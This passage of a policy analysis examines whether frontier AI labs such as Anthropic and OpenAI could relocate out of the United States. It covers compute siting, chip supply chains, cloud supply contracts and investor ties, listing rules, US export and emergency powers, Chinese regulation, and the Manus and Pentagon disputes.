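The tie to the United States is stronger, though not because labs have to be near their data centres. Google DeepMind's researchers in London can use Google's machines in Iowa, and a lab that moved to Toronto could in principle go on renting chips in Indiana. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts about three-quarters of AI supercomputer performance in the United States, but notes that a machine's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it. A lab that left the country would need the US government's permission to keep using American data centres or to take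 the chips with it. Without permission for either, it would have to replace the chips.

Moving compute out of the United States would be hard for any of the labs. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply most of the labs' data centres and have almost all of their own AI sites in the United States, according to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*. The article reports finding no good estimates of where each frontier company's compute is.

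### From a chip design to a working site

A replacement has to go through six steps, several of them at the same time.

1. Design. Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with chips of their own.
2. Manufacture. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip. The silicon typically spends three months or more in the factory.
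3. Memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Memory is now about two-thirds of the cost of a chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).
4. Packaging. TSMC joins the processors and memory, mostly in Taiwan.
5. Installation. Manufacturers build the chips into servers, and the data centre's operator connects and tests them.
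6. Grid connection. The site needs a substation and power lines, or its own power plant, before it can switch the servers on.

Epoch AI says processor manufacture, memory and packaging are the main bottlenecks in chip production and have all been in short supply since 2023. None of these bottlenecks determines which country a chip is used in. TSMC's customers can send finished chips to Indiana or Norway if export rules allow it.

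A data centre's developer chooses the site long before the chips arrive, when it commits to land and a power supply. It usually starts on the grid connection before TSMC has made the chips, because the connection takes longer. Once construction is under way, the developer can't move the substation, cooling plant or building. It could still ship the chips elsewhere, but they would be useless until another building with enough power was ready.

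The largest data centres in the United States go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, says a data centre takes 24 months to build in the United States and 42 months in Germany. He blames the difference mainly on permits and grid connections (冯, 2026, *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心*).

Builders can work faster if they find an existing building and a source of power. xAI says it built the first part of Colossus 1 in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty factory and brought in gas turbines because the grid couldn't supply enough electricity. A lab that had to leave quickly might do the same, but it would need several such sites to replace one the size of New Carlisle.

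Making the chips for a very large site takes less time than building the site. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million, judging by Epoch's comparison with Horinger, so seven or eight weeks of Broadcom's shipments would fill it. A relocating lab would still have to outbid the customers who had already ordered those chips.

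The lab's competitors would also keep buying chips. Epoch finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, quarterly sales would be six times as large after two years and 25 times as large after 42 months. A lab that spent those 42 months only replacing its existing computing power would fall far behind. It could avoid much of that by keeping its American sites running while it built the new ones, but until it shut the American sites it would be expanding elsewhere rather than moving.

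A lab that moved to China would have an even harder time finding chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

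### What Europe could offer Anthropic

In early 2026, after the Pentagon moved to bar Anthropic from defence contracts, some Europeans suggested that the company move to Europe. Leicht replied in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that no group of Western democracies could offer it comparable compute. He compared around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and a 2.2-gigawatt campus with the roughly 57,000 AI chips in all of the EU's public supercomputers.

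His European figure looks right. The four largest machines have about 54,500 chips in total: some 24,000 in JUPITER in Germany, 14,000 in Leonardo in Italy, 12,000 in LUMI in Finland and 4,500 in MareNostrum 5 in Spain.

The 2.2 gigawatts is also plausible for New Carlisle once Amazon finishes it. Epoch's figure for the planned site, 1,925 MW, leaves out cooling, and adding Epoch's usual 20% for a site of this kind gives about 2,300 MW.

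The million chips probably aren't all on that campus. Amazon said in October 2025 that it had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips running in the project and expected Anthropic to be using more than a million by the end of the year. Leicht's ratio of about 17 to 1 is still a fair measure of Anthropic's advantage over the public machines because, by the makers' specifications, a Trainium2 is about as fast as the average chip in those four machines at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training.

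Most of Europe's AI capacity is private, and its public supercomputers exist mainly for scientists, so they are a poor measure of what Europe could offer. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on a database of known and announced sites of at least 10 MW, projects that Europe will have around 2 gigawatts of AI capacity by the end of 2026. That is about twice what New Carlisle has now. Anthropic could physically fit into Europe, but only by taking roughly half of the continent's AI capacity from the customers already using it, and it would still need to replace its other American sites.

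Europe 2031 forecasts almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with 37% of it in France, but it generously assumes that developers will build most of what they have announced. The most ambitious project Leicht found, a one-gigawatt French supercomputer planned by the cloud company Fluidstack, was still a memorandum of understanding when he wrote. He didn't expect the EU's planned "gigafactories", large public-private AI data centres, to operate before 2028.

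More European capacity wouldn't necessarily give Europe a frontier lab. Draghi says that most of the data centres being built there serve American technology giants. Lenders want data centres to have a customer on a long contract. The large American cloud companies and labs will sign one, whereas many European firms buy compute a year at a time. Nscale, a British company that builds data centres for AI, sells most of its capacity to American buyers. So American companies can use much of Europe's new compute without moving their research there.

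### American labs' projects abroad

The labs and their parent companies have announced several large sites outside the United States, giving different reasons for each. OpenAI announced a data centre in northern Norway in July 2025, citing the region's cheap hydropower and cool climate. Google chose the Indian port of Visakhapatnam for a gigawatt-scale site that October, partly to serve Indian customers.

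In the Gulf, local partners can offer money as well as energy. In May 2025, OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build. OpenAI presented it as the first project in a programme for governments that want AI capacity in their own countries. In November, xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a state-backed company.

Politics and war make Gulf sites riskier than they would seem from the money alone. Redwood Research notes that the US government has pushed companies to build domestically, and in one case required a foreign partner to invest in the United States in return. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail compute growth but could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

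Cheap electricity is probably a weaker attraction for data centres than it sounds. ECFR calculates that a megawatt-hour cost about $95 on Europe's wholesale markets in 2025, and that a company using it to run the newest AI chips could earn around $8,540 by renting them out at Amazon's list prices. Electricity therefore took about 1% of the revenue, and doubling its price would take only another 1%. The effect on profit would be bigger, because large customers pay less than list prices and the chips are very expensive. But a developer would normally lose more from waiting an extra year for a grid connection than from paying a high price for power.

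OpenAI nevertheless gave energy costs as a reason for pausing its British data centre project in April 2026. It said it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment. Britain had no safety law for frontier models, though opponents of safety rules could cite the pause as a case of regulation driving a lab away. The regulation OpenAI had in mind may have been copyright law or the rules for planning and grid connections.

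## What cloud contracts and investors tie labs to

A lab that stops using a data centre may still have to pay for it. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About $70 billion of that is due within twelve months, and Anthropic had more than enough to cover it at the end of September, with $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. To pay for the rest, it needs far more revenue than the $17 billion it earned in the third quarter.

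Anthropic had to publish these figures, and many of its contracts, before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders know its contracts mainly from press releases.

### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

The table lists Anthropic's largest supply deals. The first three amounts come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The other amounts and the end dates come from *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (每日经济新闻, 2026), which used a slightly earlier version of the filing.

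| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic owes the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Even if it doesn't use the capacity |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Even if it doesn't use the capacity |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Even if it doesn't use the capacity |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Monthly |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | As it accepts delivered capacity |
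| Lambda, a US chip rental company | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | As it accepts delivered capacity |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year lease | As rent on equipment |

Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that if Anthropic bought only $70 billion of services by April 2036, it would still have to pay Amazon the other $40 billion of its minimum. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Sean notes, however, that Anthropic pays the three cloud companies only as they deliver capacity.

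The SpaceX deal comes closest to tying Anthropic to a place. According to SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026), the contracts signed in May 2026 cover capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, the two sites in Memphis. But either Anthropic or SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI, can end those contracts with 90 days' notice. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the agreed capacity, so if the same notice period applies to the later agreements, Anthropic could leave for about $9 billion.

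It's harder to tell whether the other contracts specify where the machines must be. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Anthropic blacked out large parts of them, so they could include a clause keeping the machines in the United States. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, on an investor website, repeats unconfirmed reports that leased chips will go to New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

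Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name every supplier either. In *Four of Eighteen Ties Are Named on Both Sides*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the prospectus with suppliers' filings and found a commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company that the prospectus doesn't mention.

### How a supplier finances its own customer

Several of these suppliers also invest in Anthropic. A deal that exchanges equity for cloud capacity usually works like this:

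1. The cloud company puts money into the lab, in return for shares or for notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.
2. The lab promises to buy a minimum amount of the cloud company's services over several years.
3. The cloud company builds data centres, and the lab pays to use them, partly with the money from step 1.
4. The cloud company provides more money as more machines come into service.
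5. If the lab grows, the cloud company gains from the bills and from the rising value of its stake.

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and may invest another $20 billion. It has also agreed to lend up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each tied to a milestone for computing capacity. Even if Amazon provided all of this, the $48 billion total would be less than half of what Anthropic must spend with Amazon. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers and other investors.

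Both accounts make the loans depend on the machines, but they differ on who has to meet the milestones. Mint says Anthropic does. Cape Fear Advisors, citing Amazon's quarterly report in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, says Amazon has to meet them by delivering the compute.

Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash, and Anthropic can use the notes only to pay the rent on Broadcom's equipment. Interest of 9% a year is added to the debt each quarter, so a $1 billion note grows to about $1.09 billion after a year. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. A $1 billion note would then convert into shares worth about $1.18 billion.

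Suppliers also help Anthropic borrow from others. Epoch AI explains that Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic, or the data centre company Fluidstack, stops paying. This makes the debt cheaper because Broadcom and Google have longer track records and more varied income, so lenders trust them more.

These deals make it expensive to leave the machines behind. Suppose Anthropic moved to a country where Amazon had no spare capacity, and US rules cut Anthropic off from its American data centres. It might still owe Amazon the contract minimum, which is $11 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years, while paying another provider for replacement machines. It would lose any loans tied to Amazon's future deliveries, and it couldn't use Broadcom's notes to rent chips from another company. It could keep the money investors had already paid for shares.

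Sales would suffer too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers, and 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through them, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Set To Become Largest Shareholder, Amazon Among Biggest Backers*.

Anthropic could move from San Francisco to Austin without any of these losses, because it could keep using the same machines. The contracts add almost nothing to M, the one-off cost of moving, for a lab leaving California, but they could make up most of it for a lab leaving the United States. Even 1% of Anthropic's commitments is about $9 billion, more than four times the moving cost in the earlier invented example.

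### OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle

Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their contract three times in 15 months. Microsoft's Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier until January 2025. Microsoft then announced that it would instead have a right of first refusal, meaning the first chance to provide any new capacity (Microsoft, 2025).

Microsoft gave up that right in October, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In the same deal, Microsoft received 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company. GeekWire valued that stake at about $135 billion, compared with the $13.8 billion Microsoft had invested.

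The third change, which Microsoft (2026) announced in April, lets OpenAI serve its products on any cloud. Azure remains its primary cloud and normally gets new products first. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft keeps a capped share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030. Microsoft's summary doesn't mention any country or site.

In July 2025 OpenAI also agreed with Oracle to develop 4.5 gigawatts of extra data centre capacity in the United States. OpenAI said that September that the partnership was worth more than $300 billion over five years. The sites it announced included Shackelford County in Texas and Doña Ana County in New Mexico, so the deal ties OpenAI's compute to American sites far more clearly than the published Microsoft terms do.

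Google DeepMind doesn't need a contract of this kind, because its owner, Alphabet, pays for its staff and computers. Alphabet could decide internally to move the work, but DeepMind's leaders couldn't move it without Alphabet's consent. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had rejected their request for more legal independence. If they left on their own, they would have no models, chips or budget, though some could probably raise money quickly.

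### Where the money came from

OpenAI and Anthropic raised roughly $377 billion in the rounds below.

| Date | Company | Amount | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | SoftBank (Japan) |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | ICONIQ and other US funds |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | GIC (Singapore) and Coatue (US) |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank |
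| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | Private investors |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $81.3 billion | Buyers of its publicly offered shares |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $26 billion | AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC |

These are headline totals, and investors may pay some of the money later or only if certain conditions are met. The $122 billion comes from Your AI Reference (2026). OpenAI said in March that it was worth $852 billion after a recent round, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*. A private valuation reflects what a few investors agreed to pay, while Anthropic's share price now changes every trading day.

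American investors supplied much of the money, but far from all of it. SoftBank has pledged a total of more than $60 billion to OpenAI. Gulf funds have smaller stakes. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Qatar Investment Authority was among Anthropic's investors in September 2025.

SoftBank has invested in OpenAI and is its partner in Stargate, a programme to build data centres in the United States. Japanese capital has therefore helped to pay for American sites, and SoftBank's investment hasn't drawn OpenAI to Japan.

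### What a listing in New York requires

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November well above the $83 offer price and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the record $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Alphabet and Meta were already public, so OpenAI is the only one of the five labs that is neither listed nor owned by a listed parent.

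OpenAI has confidentially filed draft IPO papers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In an interview, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, giving the work needed on safety as a reason (described in Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) relays an earlier report, without a named source, that he was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. On 4 November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would probably be ready in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*).

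To list in New York, an American company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets. The statement contains audited accounts, a description of the main risks, and the important contracts. The company can't sell shares until the statement takes effect. Afterwards it must publish annual and quarterly reports and disclose major events promptly. The exchange also sets rules for the board, though Nasdaq relaxes some of them for companies, like Anthropic, in which one holder controls most of the vote.

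None of these duties requires the company to have offices or data centres in America, or a Delaware charter. TSMC has been listed in New York since 1997 while keeping its headquarters in Taiwan. Arm, the chip designer based in Cambridge, England, chose Nasdaq over London for its 2023 listing, which raised almost $5 billion.

Foreign companies can get lighter treatment from the SEC, which usually doesn't require them to file quarterly reports. A company loses this treatment if Americans hold most of its votes and either most of its managers are American, most of its assets are in the United States, or it is run mainly from there. If Anthropic reincorporated in Ireland but its American founders still ran it from San Francisco, it would probably have to report like any American company, though it could stay on Nasdaq either way.

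Leicht argued in early 2026 that moving to Europe would force Anthropic to restart its plans for a listing and accept a weaker exchange, such as London's. Announcing a move during a share sale would have alarmed investors, but that sale is over, and a lab based in London could always have listed in New York. A lab that wants American capital has to attract American investors, which is a much weaker tie than having to be based near them.

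Anthropic's new shareholders couldn't block or force a move by vote. The seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. After the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over safety and "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Such a promise is as easy to make as a threat to leave. But if he keeps it, a mandatory safety review would delay Anthropic less, because the company would have spent some of that time on checks anyway.

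Going public makes it riskier for a lab to bluff about moving. Shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about something important, so an executive who announces a fictitious plan to leave California could face a lawsuit. Vague talk of "considering options" would still be fairly safe.

Staff may also become harder to move once they can sell their shares, because an engineer who doesn't want to follow Anthropic to another city can then afford to resign. According to Rijo, employees who join a rival lose a special class of voting stock, but that stock has no cash value.

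### Why the ties may be looser than they look

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run data centres on several continents. If a contract only sets a minimum spend, a lab might be able to meet it in Dublin or Tokyo. The main obstacle for now would be finding enough chips there.

The Microsoft deal also shows that companies rewrite even strict terms when both sides benefit. OpenAI's $50 billion deal with Amazon had put it at legal risk with Microsoft, according to a report on index.vn, and the April amendment removed that risk. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) quotes an analyst who had already concluded in October that Azure would have to compete for OpenAI's work. But a supplier has less reason to be flexible if the lab wants to stop paying altogether.

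Anthropic is trying to depend less on any one supplier. Its software can distribute work across four families of chips, and under a plan called Anthropic Direct it leases computing capacity while outside partners provide the land, power and operations (UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*). This makes it easier for Anthropic to leave Amazon or Google, but not the United States if the new capacity is also in Texas and Indiana.

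A departing lab might sublet machines it no longer needed, if its contracts allowed it. SpaceX already rents capacity to Anthropic while training its own models, which shows that rivals will rent from each other when chips are scarce. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA points out that Google's chips would be harder to sublet than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them.

Foreign investors can also ask a lab for something in their own country in return for their money. Humain, the Saudi company planning a data centre with xAI, said in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in the lab, though this doesn't prove that either deal was a condition of the other. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a message obtained by Wired that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf states soft power over the company. Even so, a site in Riyadh would expand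 a lab's operations without relocating the lab.

### Labs that raised money outside the United States

Mistral, the best-known European developer of large models, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Anthropic raised more than six times as much that month. Mistral has since borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris, which is a large sum for a European start-up but less than 1% of what Anthropic must spend with Amazon.

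American venture firms led two of Mistral's earlier funding rounds, Andreessen Horowitz in 2023 and General Catalyst in 2024, and Mistral stayed in Paris. So a lab can take American venture capital without moving to America, at least at that scale.

Chinese labs can list in Hong Kong, as Zhipu and MiniMax both did in January 2026. Together they raised about $1.2 billion, while Anthropic's share sale raised nearly seventy times as much. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the Hong Kong and US markets, because Anthropic is a far bigger business and would have attracted more money anywhere. But no company has yet raised close to $80 billion by listing outside the United States, so a lab that had to rely on another market for that much would be the first to try to raise it there.

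## Whether a US lab could move to China or an allied country

Contracts and investors make it expensive for a lab to leave the United States, and the federal government might be able to block the move. How hard the government would try depends partly on where the lab wanted to go. Opponents of safety rules most often mention China as the destination.

### Two claims about China

People who warn that strict rules would hand AI to China may mean that American labs would move there. They may also mean that the labs would stay in the US, slow down and lose their lead to Chinese labs, which is a separate concern from relocation.

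Well-known critics of regulation have mostly warned that China would gain an advantage in AI. In April 2023 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed a proposed six-month pause in AI training because it would "simply benefit China". Two months later the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that "China wins global AI dominance". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, and complained about new rules in American states. None of the three warned that an American lab would move to China. People who do predict such a move usually speak loosely of driving AI overseas, and seldom name a company that would go.

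The claim that Chinese labs would catch up could be true even if no US lab moved. It depends on how long a rule delays US labs, how far behind Chinese labs are, and whether the rule also applies to Chinese models. A rule that applies to any model sold in a territory covers Chinese models sold there, though it is hard to enforce against a model that anyone can download. A legislator worried about Chinese competition should ask how long the delay would be, which has little to do with where labs are located.

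### What a lab would face in China

A US lab that moved to China would depend on the US government's permission to use advanced American AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most advanced chips to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications for somewhat older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of normally refusing them. The lab might get some of those, or rent chips in other countries, which US rules generally allow Chinese companies to do.

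US limits on investment would be a bigger problem. A Treasury rule in force since January 2025 bars Americans from investing in Chinese companies that train models using more than 10^25 operations. The ban also covers setting up such a business from scratch, so OpenAI couldn't legally open a Shanghai subsidiary to train its next model. A Justice Department rule from April 2025 restricts China-based companies' access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data, which a lab with millions of American users would probably hold.

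The lab wouldn't escape regulation in China either. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. An official technical standard from February 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must answer at least 90% of a sample of them acceptably, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it is supposed to refuse.

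China's measures come closer to an affirmative safety requirement than anything an American state has enacted, although much of what a company must prove is political. They exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so the lab could train in Shanghai and sell only abroad. The EU and California rules would still apply to its sales in those places.

Chinese data law would also make a move to China harder. A company generally needs an official security assessment before it can send the personal data of more than a million people out of China. It also needs approval before it gives a foreign court or police force any data stored in China. Under the CLOUD Act, a lab with offices in the US and China could receive an American warrant for data that Chinese law forbids it to hand over without that approval.

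A lab that moved to China might find it harder to leave than it was to arrive. In 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to the technologies that need an export licence. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

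### Manus, which moved the other way

AI companies and staff have tended to move out of China. In 2024 Microsoft offered to transfer hundreds of its AI and cloud staff in China to other countries, including the United States. The best-documented case of a whole AI company moving is Manus, which makes an agent that can browse the web and write reports.

Butterfly Effect, which makes the AI agent Manus, started in China in 2022 and launched Manus in March 2025. After a funding round led by the American venture firm Benchmark, it moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, and *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that it laid off staff in China as part of the move. *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*,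 from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds that the company stopped offering its services in China.

The move let Manus take American venture capital despite US investment controls and use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ekonomim's *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü*. Other founders hoped the same strategy, which Small (2026) calls "Singapore-washing" in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*, would keep both Beijing and Washington from interfering with their companies. It is an example of regulatory arbitrage that worked for some months.

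Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January, and in March they barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the companies to cancel the purchase, which they had already completed.

Meta undid the deal, although someone briefed on the order told the Financial Times that it was mainly a warning, because a completed deal is hard to undo. By 12 June Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). A week later The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported a $2 billion buyback plan and said Manus was considering becoming a joint venture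 incorporated in China.

Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported on 12 August that the Chinese technology company Tencent and other original shareholders had bought Manus back from Meta. To separate the two companies, Manus asked users to copy their data, then deleted some of what they had created since the sale to Meta. It resumed independent operations under its founders on 1 September. *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) reported that by mid-October Manus was again competing in China's market for AI agents, with $500 million in new funding.

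Manus was much easier to move than a frontier lab would be, because it built its agent on other companies' models and so had no gigawatt data centres to leave behind. After it moved its headquarters and core team, China could still force a sale to be reversed, partly because two founders were within China's reach. Lancieri and colleagues model this outcome, in which a government extends its control after a company has paid to move.

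### How Washington could stop a move to an ally

Britain, Canada or an EU country would be a far more plausible destination than China, because the lab could keep most of its customers and its staff would be more willing to go. Woodruff argued in a February 2026 article for Redwood Research that the US government could prevent even such a move, and probably would.

Washington could cut off any American data centres the lab kept renting, so the assumption behind the argument is that the lab would have to take its chips, money, models and staff with it, or replace them.

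The president could stop a lab from taking its chips abroad under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules on what may leave the country. Shipping a controlled chip abroad counts as an export even if the owner is moving it to another of its own buildings. Companies can generally send AI chips to Britain without a licence at present, but the government could change that without Congress's approval. The regulations also cover goods made abroad with American software or equipment. The United States used this power in 2020 to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan, and Redwood Research expects the government could put similar pressure on a departing lab's suppliers.

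The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to stop a lab from moving money abroad. Once he declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A lab couldn't easily relocate without such transactions, because it would have to pay foreign landlords and transfer assets to foreign companies. Wilful violations of the export rules or of IEEPA can bring up to 20 years in prison.

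A lab couldn't keep such a move secret, because it would need to move millions of chips and hundreds or thousands of staff, whereas smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time. Redwood Research compares the public reaction to the one that would follow if the arms maker Lockheed Martin announced a move to Canada. A president would have strong reasons to step in, since the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats American dominance in AI as a matter of national security.

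| What the lab needs | How Washington could stop it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Its existing chips | Require an export licence and refuse it | Hardly any, if the government wants to use the power |
| New chips from Taiwan | Apply export rules to goods made with American technology | Nvidia would lose sales, and the host country would object |
| Its money | Block transfers under IEEPA | The president must declare a foreign threat |
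| Its models | Require an export licence, or use IEEPA | The law on model weights is unsettled |
| Its staff | No comparable power | Researchers can resign and emigrate |

A lab's models are its weakest legal tie to the US. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote an export rule for the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May. IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A lab could try the same argument, though nobody knows whether a court would treat a trained model like a film or a book.

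### Objections and replies

President Trump has allowed more chip sales to China, so it is less clear that he would stop a lab from taking chips to Canada. Redwood Research replies that chip sales bring profits, jobs and tax revenue to the United States and make other countries depend on American suppliers, while a lab's departure would do neither. A government can also stop chip sales more easily than it can bring a company back. This distinction is reasonable, but a president who likes deals might let a lab leave in return for investment or a share of its revenue.

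Courts might also intervene. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. Redwood Research considers that ruling a poor guide to how courts would treat a ban on a transaction, because tariffs are taxes and IEEPA was written for measures like transaction bans. The export rules are even harder to challenge, because Congress has largely exempted decisions under them from ordinary judicial review. A lab could still bring constitutional claims, but its rivals would be training new models while it waited for a judgment.

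A third objection is that a lab might leave slowly, by putting new staff and data centres abroad until the American part no longer mattered much. Redwood Research expects that to provoke a backlash too, and points out that the lab would still need American banks and cloud companies. This reply is less convincing than the earlier ones. The Biden administration required companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States, but the government has since rescinded that rule. It hasn't tried to stop the labs' London offices or OpenAI's data centre projects in Norway and Abu Dhabi, though these are small compared with what the labs have at home. The government might object if a larger share moved abroad, but nobody has said how large that share would have to be.

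### An order to cut off foreigners

The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could act quickly against a model. It ordered Anthropic to end access to its newest models for people who weren't American citizens, according to 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, which relays a report by Politico. Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone.

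Britain asked for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban and was refused (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). White House officials had said the request had "zero chance" (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). By 1 July the United States was opening access again, according to Knudsen (2026, *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*).

The order lasted only weeks, and no court tested it. But Anthropic complied at once, which weakens the objection that Washington has no practical way to control models. If Anthropic had been based in London but kept its models on American machines, a similar order might have cut it off from its own product.

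### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to consider leaving the US in 2026. Its contracts barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, says he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term. The company refused on 26 February.

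On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. It also began asking contractors to certify that they weren't using the products. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September. Anthropic claims that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*).

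Allied governments saw a chance to attract Anthropic. British officials drew up proposals ranging from a larger London office to a second stock market listing there, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. The Prime Minister's office supported the proposals, and the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Amodei to invite the company there.

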